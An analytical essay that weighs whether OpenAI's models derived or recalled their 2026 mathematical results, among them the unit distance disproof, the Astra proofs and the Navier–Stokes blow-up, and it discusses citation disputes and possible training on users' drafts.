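When a literature search finds no earlier solution, specialists can still read the proof and pick out the ideas they already know. Nine mathematicians did this for OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture in May 2026, and others did it less formally for the ten proofs the company released in August.

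### From Erdős's grid to number fields

In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. Points in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős did better by using a longer distance in the grid. The number 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², so a point deep inside a large grid has 16 others at distance √65. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 turns those distances into one unit and gives about 8n pairs. The best choice of distance gives roughly n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs for some constant C. The exponent falls towards 1 as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it would do so even for the best possible arrangements.

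The model disproved the unit distance conjecture by showing that, for infinitely many n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1+δ) unit distances, where δ is a fixed positive number. The original proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that 0.014 works. OpenAI (2026) describes the model as a general-purpose one that it was testing on a collection of Erdős problems.

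*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* contains a shorter version of the proof and comments from all nine mathematicians. Some, such as Thomas Bloom and Noga Alon, knew the problem well. Others, such as Daniel Litt, Arul Shankar and Melanie Matchett Wood, knew the number theory but had little or no experience with the problem.

The points of Erdős's grid correspond to the Gaussian integers, numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These belong to a number field, a system made by adding roots of polynomials to the ordinary fractions. The degree of a field measures how much larger it is than the fractions, and for the Gaussian integers it is 2. The new proof uses fields whose degree, 2f, keeps growing. Each number in such a field has f different positions in the plane, one for each essentially different way of writing the field as complex numbers. The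 proof selects numbers for which all f positions lie within a fixed distance of the origin, and then plots only one position for each. In the shortened version,

$$\text{points}\le A^f,\quad 2\times\text{pairs}\ge B^f,\quad\text{so}\quad \frac{\log(2\times\text{pairs})}{\log(\text{points})}\ge\frac{\log B}{\log A}>1,$$

where A and B don't depend on f. If A were 100 and B were 110, the exponent would be at least 1.02 however large the set became.

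Two plotted points are one unit apart if they differ by a number of absolute value 1, so the extra pairs come from such numbers. The shortened proof constructs these numbers from a single prime, 101, which splits into f pairs of factors in these fields. Each pair allows k + 1 choices, and the proof gives at least (k + 1)^f / r^(2f) such numbers. Since r is fixed, a large enough k gives enough of them for the proof.

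### Known tools, and a step that looked new

The nine recognised most of the proof's ingredients. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar argument to produce a number with special properties from small primes. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich had shown in the 1960s how to build infinite towers of fields that keep r under control. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which infinitely many primes split completely, which is more than the proof needs. Other mathematicians had used such towers to construct codes and pack spheres.

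Those were problems in many dimensions, where fields of high degree are a natural tool. According to *Remarks*, letting the degree grow was new for a problem about the plane. Sawin explains that people had missed it because the obvious way to generalise Erdős's grid is to choose one larger field and take more and more points from it. Every such field gives Erdős's bound again, so nothing suggests that a sequence of larger fields would help. Jacob Tsimerman had briefly looked for a counterexample using fields of bounded degree. He thought of increasing the degree, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

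Some details of the original proof are weak evidence that the model didn't recall a complete solution. The model used many primes where one is enough, and a weaker version of an argument that Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna had already published in a stronger form. It also used a type of tower that made the notation slightly harder. An expert who had found the proof earlier might well have written a simpler one. But the model probably did use the published tools. Victor Wang, another of the nine, thinks its chain of thought likely shows that it drew on Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna's work.

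The nine quote some of that chain of thought, including a passage suggesting that the best arrangements might need numbers of enormous degree, and that this might be "a source of possible counterexamples". Shankar reports that most of the text was about trying to disprove the conjecture. The model went quickly through a wide range of ideas and became methodical once it reached the crucial one. This looks more like a search than the recall of a stored proof.

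However, the public has seen only a rewritten summary of this text, and it isn't clear whether the nine read anything fuller. A summary can leave out failed attempts and mentions of papers, the parts that matter most here. The proof is also weaker evidence than raw output would be, because although the model generated the mathematics in one attempt, people then improved the presentation with Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. That editing may have removed phrases or notation that would have pointed to an older paper.

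### How surprising was the idea?

Timothy Gowers would have recommended the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, without hesitation. But he was relieved to learn that the model had found a counterexample rather than a proof, because he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky. He thought a proof would need a major new idea.

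Gowers suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. If the shortest sufficient set of hints has k bits and the expert then needs time t, the difficulty is roughly 2ᵏ + t. The first term covers trying every possible hint of that length. For the unit distance problem, the first hint would be to look for a counterexample. In principle that is one bit, but Gowers counts it as more because he had thought about the problem and never considered that the conjecture might be false. A later hint, which Sawin suggested, is to try fields of increasing degree while keeping the primes bounded.

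Gowers guesses that the full set of hints would be fairly short and much shorter than for Larry Guth and Nets Katz's celebrated work on a related problem of Erdős. He calls this wild speculation and says he lacks the number theory background to assess the proof in detail.

If he is right, the model had less to find, which makes it easier to believe that it derived the proof. But for the same reason, a very small leak could have helped. A prompt that asked for a disproof would have supplied the first hint. Smithsonian magazine's *Mathematicians Puzzled Over a Famous Problem for 80 Years* reports that Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist at Leiden University, complained that OpenAI had disclosed nothing about the prompts, training data or computing resources.

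The result surprised Bloom, but less so once he learned that it was a counterexample, and less still once he saw that it was a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's construction. He thinks people missed it because nobody combined time spent on the problem, a serious attempt to disprove the conjecture, faith that other number fields were worth trying, and enough knowledge of the theory to finish the proof. He gives only "a moderated yes" when considering whether the proof teaches us more about discrete geometry.

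Litt, who checked the proof at OpenAI's request, called it clever and natural. It was the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he found exciting in itself. But he compares the problem to a few other well-known ones that turned out to have short, clever solutions, and suspects there are more like them. Wood believes that if someone had assembled the same experts a month earlier to look for a counterexample, they would have found one in about the time they spent studying the model's.

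The model very probably derived the decisive step, using tools it had learned from the literature. These reservations are not evidence of recall, because an idea can be within reach of experts without anyone having published it, and a disproof of such a famous conjecture would very likely have been noticed. Sawin was more cautious in Smithsonian magazine, saying that "as far as we can tell" humans had not come up with the idea.

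### Ten proofs for $2,000

The ten results that OpenAI released on 1 August 2026 came from an internal version of its model Astra. The manuscript is 249 pages long, according to Quartz (2026).

OpenAI estimated that the tokens needed to find the solutions would cost roughly $2,000 at the prices of Sol, an existing model. Its announcement and Scientific American both give this as the total, but Willison, who wrote about the release on the same day, understood the claim as less than $2,000 for each problem. OpenAI gave no count of its failures, and Willison objected to this. Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that OpenAI's Noam Brown confirmed the company had tried other major problems without success.

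The unreported failures matter more than the low cost, since deriving a proof could also have cost little. If a company tries many problems and publishes only the successes, those are presumably the problems for which the literature already contained most of what the proof needed. A reader who sees ten successes and no failures can't tell how strong this selection was.

The model's account of how each proof came about is weaker evidence than the unpublished trace, because the model wrote the account when it already had the proof. The account can present the successful route as the obvious one, omit abandoned attempts, and give a plausible reason for a step that the model actually recalled from a paper. The trace may also be unfaithful, but it shows the order in which ideas appeared and whether the model named a paper before the key step. In Hu and colleagues' experiment on Claude Sonnet 4,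 summarising the reasoning removed nearly all the evidence that the model had trained on a passage.

The mathematician Levent Alpöge gave the ten problems to Fable, a model from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, with a generic prompt and no internet access. It solved five within a day, and Alpöge thought only one of its proofs used basically the same argument as Astra's. This difference makes it less likely that both models were reproducing the same stored proofs. But Fable was given problems that Alpöge knew an AI could solve, and the two models had probably learned from much of the same literature.

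### Yuen and the missing explanation

Henry Yuen had worked for years on one of the ten problems. It concerns games in which a referee sends questions to two players who share a quantum state but can't communicate. If the players can't always win a single game, the problem is how quickly their chance of winning every copy falls as they play more copies at once. That chance may not be the product of their chances in each copy, because they can coordinate their answers across copies. In 2016 Yuen proved that it falls at least at a polynomial rate, and the new proof shows that it falls exponentially.

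Yuen (2026) says in his first comments, in *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, that the argument starts from his own paper. It gets past the limits of his strategy with techniques that he thinks operator theorists and functional analysts probably know "in some collective fashion". He had tried GPT-5.5 on the problem a month earlier, and it had made little progress.

Yuen couldn't say where the decisive step came from. He wrote that the model's narration was "interesting but opaque", with a leap of intuition where it finds the right way to represent the players' quantum state. The paper didn't clarify the step either. It explained routine material at length, then introduced the crucial construction in its fourth section as if it were obvious. Yuen says this style would normally make him suspect that someone was hiding something.

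He was commenting a day after the release and had not yet understood the proof, so his reading is preliminary. But it shows a common difficulty, which is that the person who knows a problem best can recognise what came from previous work on it but may not know the field the new step came from. Yuen asked to hear from experts who found the calculations familiar. Until one of them answers, we can't tell whether the model invented the construction or adapted it from a standard method.

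### Missing citations and the charge of misconduct

Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University made the strongest accusation. OpenAI's ball-packing proof presented his 2016 argument as new, and he told Scientific American that OpenAI was deliberately disregarding other people's work, which he said pointed to research misconduct.

Francesco Fournier-Facio of Cambridge made a different complaint about the non-sofic group (a group that simpler groups can't approximate). OpenAI had announced that none of its ten problems had seen progress on the main result for at least a decade, but the proof for this one depended on papers from 2016 and 2019. He thought OpenAI's mathematicians had done their best to credit the earlier ideas in their paper, and he blamed the company's publicity.

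The Rényi Institute (2026) in Budapest, where Gábor Kun works, supports this distinction. Kun had shown that the finite networks that approximate certain groups split into well-connected pieces. He and Andreas Thom had then worked out what follows if the approximation is a single piece. Astra's proof adds a way to match the separate pieces and extract one to which the second theorem applies. According to the institute, the manuscript cites both results as the main inputs to this part of the proof.

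OpenAI replied that it took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting the standards expected of human mathematicians. It changed the wording of its announcement and planned small updates to the paper. This doesn't really answer Miller, who complained about credit, not correctness.

A third dispute shows how hard it is to judge whether a new use of a familiar technique is original. One of the ten results is that computing the permanent, a polynomial in the entries of an n × n table of numbers, takes at least about n² log log n additions and multiplications. Two readers criticised this result in comments on a blog post by the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson, *Enough with all the world-historic milestones*. One called it just an application of a method from the 1980s that any specialist would try first. The other agreed that the techniques were classical and complained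 that the paper described them at length without proper credit, but thought that applying them to the permanent was non-trivial. Aaronson asked why, if it was so easy, the bound for such a famous polynomial had been stuck at n² for decades. A step can look routine once somebody has shown that it works, which makes experts' judgements after the fact less reliable.

A paper's citations don't show whether the model recalled a result or found it by itself. A model can recall a theorem and cite it correctly, as Astra may have done with Kun and Thom's theorem, or find an argument by itself and fail to cite an earlier version. In August, people prepared the manuscripts with the model after it had found the proofs, so a reference could also have been left out at that stage.

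Wood explains in *Remarks* that when a human mathematician doesn't cite closely related work, colleagues assume they didn't know it, because professional norms require mathematicians to credit the ideas they use. She says this assumption fails for a language model, which is in some sense familiar with all the earlier work and doesn't reliably follow those norms. In Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, she says that a human who knew the results and left them out would be guilty of professional malpractice.

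A missing citation is therefore about as likely if the model derived the argument as if it recalled it. Miller may well be right to complain about credit, and the argument is close enough to his that borrowing is plausible. To show that it came from his paper, he would need a match in arbitrary details, like the labels that ProofCouncil copied from Schwartz.

### Seven hundred manuscripts in October

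Most of the results in OpenAI's 722 manuscripts of October 2026 came from a single prompt. The release partly answers Willison's objection, because readers can now see that most of the company's attempts produced nothing. If the prompts were generic, it's also unlikely that a human supplied the ideas. But the release doesn't show whether the ideas were already in the model's training data.

Mathematicians can't read this many proofs as carefully as they read the disproof of the unit distance conjecture. In June, First Proof needed thirty specialists to referee about 40 solutions, with two or three on each, and the referees had a human solution for comparison. Even at that rate, 722 manuscripts would need roughly 540 specialists and between 1,400 and 2,200 reports. If the manuscripts were as long as those in August, they would fill about 18,000 pages.

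Length also discourages careful reading. Wang says checking the unit distance proof went smoothly because the complete argument fits in a few pages, and that people might have been less willing to check a longer one. Readers need a reason to look, too. In August, Miller and Yuen recognised their own work within days, but the ten problems were important and the release was major news in their fields. A mathematician who proved an obscure lemma may never open the manuscript that uses it.

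Experts could instead read a random sample. If they examined 40 of the manuscripts and found that 12 took their decisive idea from an uncited paper, the estimate for the whole release would be 30%, with a 95% margin of error of about 14 points. That estimate would be a useful prior for each unread manuscript, though it couldn't show which ones had borrowed their ideas. Language models could search for related papers, as they did for the Erdős problems, and specialists could then concentrate on the closest matches.

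### Judging a step that only looks new

Experts are most reliable when they work out what each idea does in a proof, which they can test by changing the proof. When Sawin replaced the model's many primes with one, the unit distance argument still worked, so the complicated choice of primes was not essential. Without the growing degree, the argument gives only Erdős's old bound. Experts can test the proof for the non-sofic group in the same way, and they have already extended that result. MathWorld's *Soficity Conjecture* lists Kun and Thom's stronger version of part of the argument and a further example by Fournier-Facio.

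Experts can then say whether the decisive idea is new to them, but that depends on what they have read and remembered. Thom's experience shows why their judgement can't settle where a model got the idea. According to Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026), he and a colleague in Dresden had spent months talking to ChatGPT about the problem of matching the pieces before OpenAI announced its proof. The Rényi Institute describes the matching step as new, and it would look like the model's own contribution to a reader who had only the published literature.

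Thom asked OpenAI whether his conversations had entered the training data or been available to the model while it worked. Mark Sellke of OpenAI replied that this had not happened. Thom believes the answer covered only direct access, and he later called it dishonest. He doesn't claim to have proof. On 29 June he had turned off the setting that allows training on his chats, but that doesn't rule out training on his earlier conversations.

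His main evidence is that Astra used the same approach as he did, although most researchers favoured methods based on quantum games. This is suggestive, but the approach starts from Kun and Thom's published theorem, and a model that had read their paper might have used it without seeing the chats. Mowshowitz quotes a report that Fable, which had no access to ChatGPT's conversations, also proved that non-sofic groups exist. OpenAI's proof was already public by then, so Fable's success doesn't show whether Astra relied on the chats either.

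In InternetUA's *Математик Андреас Том просить OpenAI довести, що вона не використала його роботу* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by The Verge, Thom points out that only OpenAI can check whether it used his work. He wants the company to disclose the relevant data if it denies using unpublished research. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), published under European law, covers the types and quantities of data, which can't show whether a particular conversation about matching expanders was included.

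## OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and the unpublished drafts

Five weeks after its August release, OpenAI announced a proof about the much more famous Navier–Stokes problem. Two mathematicians working on closely related equations had been putting their unpublished drafts into Codex, and one of them publicly asked whether the drafts had helped OpenAI's model. As with Thom's chats, the question is whether an idea passed from a user to the model. The mathematicians had no finished proof of this result for the model to copy.

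### Blow-up under a smooth force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how a fluid moves. For a fluid of constant density that can't be compressed, they are

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial t}+(u\cdot\nabla)u=f+\Delta u-\nabla p,\qquad \operatorname{div}u=0,$$

where u is the velocity at each point, p is the pressure and f is any outside force. The first two terms give the fluid's acceleration, and Δu is the effect of viscosity, the internal friction that evens out differences in speed. The Clay Mathematics Institute made these equations the subject of one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000. The problem asks whether a smooth flow in three dimensions always stays smooth or can "blow up", meaning that its speed becomes infinite within a finite time.

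Charles Fefferman's official description of the problem lists four statements, and proving any one of them solves it. In statements A and B, a flow with no outside force always stays smooth, either in unlimited space (A) or in periodic space (B). In C and D, a flow can break down in those same two settings, possibly under a smooth outside force. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of C and D. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid that starts at rest, and a vortex shrinks, stretches and speeds up without limit while the total energy stays finite. Because the proof uses a force, it doesn't decide A or B.

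Zhen Lei and Xiao Ren of Fudan University have since rewritten the proof in two papers, *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing, Part I* (2026) and *Part II* (2026), which total more than 280 pages. If the blow-up happens at time t = 1, the top speed in their version is at least a constant times (1 − t)^(−(1+δ)/2), where δ is a positive number below 1/200. This bound rises slightly more than tenfold each time the time left before the blow-up shrinks by a factor of 100.

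### From 15 August to 8 September

Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, had worked for about a year on simpler fluid equations, using Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Most of the dates below come from the two sides' accounts.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge obtain blow-up with a smooth force for the Euler equations (Navier–Stokes without viscosity) and the Boussinesq equations (a fluid with varying density) |
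| 22 August | Lean confirms their proof |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears a rumour that somebody has solved two Millennium problems, and starts its own attempt |
| 3 September | Buckmaster writes to a mathematician at OpenAI, who asks for details and offers computing power |
| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish their Navier–Stokes proof |
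| 6 September | OpenAI finishes its Lean check and speaks to Buckmaster twice |
| 7 September, 11:58 p.m. | Buckmaster releases the pair's results and his account of events |
| 8 September, about noon | OpenAI releases its proof |

The agents took about 88 hours. If they finished on 5 September, the first of them started between 8 a.m. on 1 September and 8 a.m. on 2 September, so OpenAI launched them within about a day of hearing the rumour.

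The rumoured solution to a Millennium problem that OpenAI had set out to match did not exist. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, the pair had only what they believed was a proof for an easier version of Navier–Stokes, which they had not yet verified.

### The case for a leak

Live Science reports that Buckmaster put drafts into Codex throughout the project. Whether OpenAI could train on them depends on the pair's accounts. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that OpenAI may train on content from personal ChatGPT and Codex accounts unless the user opts out, but excludes business products and the API by default. Buckmaster paid OpenAI large sums from his research funds, but neither his statement nor OpenAI's announcement specifies the kind of account.

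The dates don't rule out training on the drafts. OpenAI started training the model six days after Lean confirmed the pair's proof, and the company switched to a version with more training during the run. Many of the drafts were much older than that.

Buckmaster's second reason was that he doubted a model given only the problem statement would choose, within days, to attack the Millennium problem using a smooth force. He and Alpöge had quietly chosen this route, and he knew of almost nobody else who was taking it.

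This argument seems weaker than it first looks, because the official problem already includes the option of using a force. OpenAI gave its agents all four statements, assigning A and B to different groups from C and D. Two of the four allow a force, so on Gowers's scale of hints, "use a force" is worth about one bit. A hint about how to use the force would be worth far more.

The timing is also suspicious, and OpenAI doesn't dispute it. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged that the company had known of the pair's work and wrote, "We were curious if ours could do it too." The rumour clearly influenced which problem OpenAI worked on. It may also have made the staff more willing to spend millions of dollars, because they believed somebody had already succeeded. But a rumour that didn't name the right equations probably didn't include a method. Buckmaster's account is more worrying.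 He reports that Alpöge had received tips that information about their progress had reached OpenAI, but he doesn't say what the information was.

Finally, OpenAI changed its description of the human input. By Buckmaster's account, its staff first told him on 6 September that they had simply given the model the problem statement. He learned during the call that a whole team had worked on the problem. They had started with the unforced version, tried easier problems such as Euler, and used Codex to write the prompt they had shown him. OpenAI's announcement two days later confirms much of this. Staff gave the Navier–Stokes agents the solution other agents had found for Euler, and used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

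The correction shows that the first description was unreliable, but a hurried summary of a large project could be wrong whether or not there was a leak. The company's own staff supplied the corrections, and everything they added concerns how they organised the search, not mathematical ideas from outside.

Buckmaster also asked whether OpenAI had trained the model on his Codex sessions. According to Scientific American, he alleges that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI denied that the model had access to Buckmaster's prompts but wouldn't answer the question about training. However, Buckmaster wrote that he had not seen OpenAI's proof and did not know how the model had found it or whether OpenAI had used his data.

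The two sides also disagree about how OpenAI behaved during the calls. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports Buckmaster's allegation that Bubeck wanted to leave Alpöge off the author list because Alpöge works for a competitor. The allegation matters for credit, but it isn't evidence about where the proof came from.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before its release, and that nobody accessed specific user data to solve the problem. Mark Chen, its chief research officer, told reporters that no people or AI systems had searched user data for this purpose, according to The Next Web. But the company also said "we cannot rule out that de-identified data derived from their usage" had helped improve its models, though it thought this unlikely.

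De-identified data is data from which a company has removed names and other details that identify a particular person. This can leave the mathematics in a draft intact, so a model could still learn the authors' idea from it. The term could cover the text of a session, a summary of it, or only a record of which answers users accepted. Such a record would hardly reveal a proof technique.

The denial and the admission therefore concern different ways the pair's work could have reached the model. OpenAI denies that an agent retrieved the work by opening the pair's files during the run. If the model had learned from their sessions during training, it could have recalled an idea without opening any files, and OpenAI might not have noticed.

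OpenAI's other defence is that the proofs "differ significantly" and that, for the Euler equations, even the theorems differ. The pair's Euler result needs a smooth force, while OpenAI's agents proved blow-up with no force.

The difference between the theorems is weaker evidence than it sounds. Zero is a smooth force, so an unforced blow-up is also a blow-up with a smooth force. OpenAI's result is therefore stronger, but a model could have reached it by starting from the pair's method and removing the force. Buckmaster thought the pair's unfinished work suggested a path to the unforced equations. In November, he, Alpöge and Matei Coiculescu followed such a path. They write in *Finite-Time Singularity Formation for the Three-Dimensional Euler Equations* (2026) that their unforced proof follows the approach behind the forced results.

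Descriptions of the methods also conflict. Altman wrote that the approaches appeared to be different, which Buckmaster disputes. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that Bubeck told a press briefing the model had solved Euler by totally different means, but it describes OpenAI's method for Navier–Stokes as similar to the pair's. These were first impressions, formed within a day of the releases by people with an interest in the answer. Experts have since studied the proofs more closely.

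### The programme both teams started from

A resemblance between the two proofs could be innocent, because both teams started from the published work of Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. Fefferman told Quanta Magazine that they were the heroes of the story. Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea and describes his own work with Alpöge as completing their programme.

Laín-Sanclemente, who has developed the method further with them, explains it in *Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (2026). The method starts with a smooth flow and adds a small ripple in a small region. The existing flow stretches the ripple and makes it stronger. Once the ripple is strong enough, it stretches and strengthens a finer ripple inside it, and the process repeats without end. The time each ripple needs to grow shrinks so quickly that infinitely many ripples can grow in a finite time.

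Suppose, with invented numbers, that each layer moves half as fast as the one before and its velocity varies over a quarter of the distance. The speeds add up to at most 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times the first. But the rate at which velocity changes from place to place doubles with every layer, so it grows without limit. In actual constructions, the layers shrink far faster.

At each stage, the new layer solves the equations only approximately, and the outside force corrects the remaining error. Keeping the sum of infinitely many such corrections smooth is difficult. In 2023 Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa obtained blow-up for the Euler equations with a force that has roughly one and a half derivatives, as Zheng (2026) explains in *Finite-time blowup of the IPM equation from smooth initial data without forcing*. The Millennium problem requires a force with infinitely many derivatives.

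They came closer in 2024 with the equation for a fluid seeping through a porous material, using a force that was smooth in space but not in time. With Fan Zheng, they also proved blow-up for a version of Navier–Stokes in which the damping is much weaker than real viscosity. So before Buckmaster and Alpöge's results, the literature already contained the cascade, a force that was smooth in space for one equation, and a blow-up with some damping. Tao (2026) describes Buckmaster and Alpöge's advance as making the force fully smooth for several equations, including Euler.

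OpenAI's agents could read this literature because they had a cached version of the internet. In *Extending the Córdoba-Martínez-Zoroa IPM Blow-Up to Uniformly Space-Time Smooth Forcing* (2026), the pair and Coiculescu report using Claude to identify the key elements of the earlier proof and reproduce the argument. Claude's first version of the new result was overly complicated and closer to the earlier proof than the published version is. If Claude could start from the published papers, a stronger model presumably could too.

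Because the proof and the drafts have a common source, their similar strategy is weaker evidence of a leak. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained on the drafts would try a cascade with a smooth force 90% of the time, and a model that had read only the published papers would try it 60% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, which would raise someone's odds of a leak from 1:9 to 1:6.

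The first version of OpenAI's paper did not cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. Riehl (2026) found that the company replaced the file at 19:09 GMT on the day of the release with a version that was a page longer and included the citations. For the reasons Wood gives, the missing citations are weak evidence of whether the model used their papers. The agents' browsing records would show whether the agents opened those papers.

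### What the pulses do

Lei and Ren's account allows a closer comparison of the methods. Write U for an existing flow and w for a small, rapidly varying addition. The term (u·∇)u in the equations then becomes

$$(U\cdot\nabla)U+\big[(U\cdot\nabla)w+(w\cdot\nabla)U\big]+(w\cdot\nabla)w.$$

The middle bracket contains the effect of the existing flow on the addition and is the source of the amplification in both methods. The methods differ in how they treat the last term, which is the effect of the addition on itself.

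Laín-Sanclemente explains that mathematicians building a layer cascade choose the shape of each layer to make the last term negligible, and let the force absorb what remains. Tao likewise notes that the fine layers barely affect the coarse ones.

OpenAI's proof relies on the last term. It starts with a vortex that collapses towards a point while keeping roughly the same shape. This vortex doesn't satisfy the equations, and the error grows too violently for a smooth force to supply. The proof therefore adds pulses, which are short bursts of fine oscillation inside a ring around the vortex. A pulse's average velocity is zero, but the average product of two of its velocity components need not be:

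$$\langle a\cos s\rangle=0,\qquad \langle a\cos s\cdot b\cos s\rangle=\frac{ab}{2}.$$

That product measures how much momentum the pulse carries across the ring. The pulses are chosen to carry exactly the momentum that the collapsing vortex lacks. Rounds of smaller corrections then reduce the remaining error until a smooth force can account for it.

In a cascade, the coarse flow drives the fine one, and in OpenAI's proof the fine oscillations also affect the coarse flow. This use of oscillations is well known. Lei and Ren connect it with convex integration, a technique that Buckmaster and others had used to construct irregular solutions of fluid equations. In OpenAI's version, Lei and Ren single out the requirement that the pulses satisfy the equations of the flow they sit in, which limits the directions in which the pulses can carry momentum.

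Viscosity is the other important difference. It damps fine ripples much more than coarse ones, which is why the published cascades worked only with weaker damping. OpenAI's pulses grow at first because the vortex stretches them, and then viscosity damps them out. The proof uses this decay to confine each pulse to a short time.

Laín-Sanclemente nevertheless lists both of OpenAI's manuscripts among the works that use layer cascades. For Navier–Stokes, this is hard to reconcile with Lei and Ren's account, because he contrasts cascades with constructions based on a collapsing profile of fixed shape, and OpenAI's proof has such a profile. Lei and Ren's description deserves more weight because they worked through the whole argument, while he was naming examples in a talk. However, the proof may combine the two strategies, since its pulses sit in a sequence of increasingly fine bands.

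The classification looks more convincing for Euler. Zheng describes the unforced construction as adding localised oscillations and corrections to earlier solutions, which sounds much like a cascade. If it is one, Bubeck's remark about totally different means was too strong. OpenAI's agents may have been closer to the pair's method on Euler than on Navier–Stokes, even though Euler is where the company stresses the difference. Staff gave the Euler solution to the Navier–Stokes agents, so an idea borrowed for the first proof could have influenced the second.

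Judging by the published evidence, the decisive step in the Navier–Stokes proof probably didn't come from the drafts. The pair had not reached full viscosity, and nothing they released in September uses pulses to support a collapsing vortex. But outsiders have seen only the papers, and a year of Codex sessions could contain abandoned ideas that aren't in them.

A detail shared by the proof and an earlier draft would be weak evidence of recall if the mathematics forces it. The vortex has a speed of about λ^(−1−δ) over a distance λ, so it stretches the pulses at a rate of about λ^(−2−δ). Viscosity damps an oscillation of frequency q at a rate of q². For growth and decay to balance, q must be about λ^(−1−δ/2), the frequency the proof uses. Anyone who tried pulses on this vortex would have to choose it, so finding the same exponent in a draft would mean little. A matching arbitrary choice would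 be much stronger evidence. In Lei and Ren's version, for example, the starting profile for the vortex has a swirl proportional to R^(1/10)/(1 + Z²), where R is the distance from the axis and Z is the distance along it. If OpenAI's manuscript also has this formula, finding it in an old draft would be hard to explain as coincidence.

Even a striking match might not show that the model trained on the drafts. The pair had used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which might have suggested the idea to them. A later OpenAI model could well suggest it again without access to their sessions.

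The pair's later papers can't settle the question either. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, noted on 20 November that Alpöge and Buckmaster had gone on to unforced Navier–Stokes, with heavy use of AI. This suggests that their programme could reach the full equations. But OpenAI's proof had been public for ten weeks by then, so any resemblance could have come from the pair borrowing from OpenAI. Only drafts dated before 5 September are useful for comparison.

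### 130 billion tokens

OpenAI reports that its agents used about 130 billion output tokens and sent 2.7 million messages in solving Navier–Stokes. The successful group had on the order of 10,000 agents running at once. These figures give

$$\frac{130\times10^9}{2.7\times10^6}\approx48{,}000\ \text{tokens per message},\qquad \frac{130\times10^9}{10^4}=13\ \text{million tokens per agent}.$$

Each agent sent about 270 messages on average. Most of the 48,000 tokens were presumably reasoning before a message, because a message of that length would fill about 30 pages.

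An average of 13 million tokens per agent over 88 hours is about 41 tokens a second, a plausible speed for a large model. But the agents can't all have worked for the full 88 hours, because OpenAI moved most of them to Navier–Stokes only after a group of nearly 100 had solved Euler, which took about 50 hours. If that group started at the beginning of the 88 hours and nearly all the Navier–Stokes work came after it solved Euler, the speed was about 95 tokens a second. The total of 130 billion tokens may also include those used by groups that failed, so the average per agent is only a rough guide.

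The proof is 166 pages long. At an assumed 1,500 tokens per page of dense mathematics, that is about 250,000 tokens. The agents used roughly 520,000 times as many, and the average agent wrote enough text for 52 copies of the proof. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (Gamburd, 2026) gives the length of the Lean version as 616,000 lines. At 15 tokens a line, that is about 9 million tokens, still less than the average agent wrote.

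Writing out a memorized proof would take far fewer than 130 billion tokens, but the total alone can't rule out recitation, because one agent could have recited the proof while thousands of others failed to produce it. The elapsed time is better evidence. At 41 tokens a second, a single agent could write 250,000 tokens in under two hours, so if the model had known the proof, at least one agent would probably have produced it on the first day. OpenAI complicated this inference by switching to a further trained version of the model during the run, and its announcement doesn't give the time of the switch.

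A borrowed idea, by contrast, shortens the search for a proof but does not eliminate it. In Gowers's formula 2ᵏ + t, a leaked hint reduces k, the number of bits an expert still has to guess, but does not reduce t, the time needed to turn the hints into a proof. For a 166-page argument with many delicate estimates, t is bound to be large.

Suppose there were 16 plausible strategies, only one of which works, and testing each one properly took 130 billion tokens. A team that knew the right strategy would use 130 billion tokens, while a team that tried them in random order would test 8.5 on average and use about 1.1 trillion. On these invented numbers, OpenAI's total is what we would expect from a team with a hint, but also from a team that got lucky or could recognise bad strategies early. Nobody knows how many tokens the search would have used without a hint, so the total is only weak evidence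 about whether the idea was borrowed.

### Records and reruns that could settle it

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have published an independent audit of the training data or the agents' logs. Lei and Ren's papers and Laín-Sanclemente's notes cover only the mathematics. OpenAI holds most of the useful evidence and could easily provide some of it.

The pair's account settings are the simplest record to check. If they had opted out of training, or had used only products that OpenAI excludes from training by default, their sessions should not have been in the training data. If the settings allowed training, OpenAI could have used the sessions, but this doesn't show that it did.

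The prompts would show whether a person supplied a mathematical idea. OpenAI offered to show Buckmaster and Alpöge all of them, but only described them in its announcement. An outside mathematician should also see the summaries that Codex passed between the groups, since an idea could have entered there. If the pulses don't appear in any of this text before an agent mentions them, a leak through the staff becomes much less likely.

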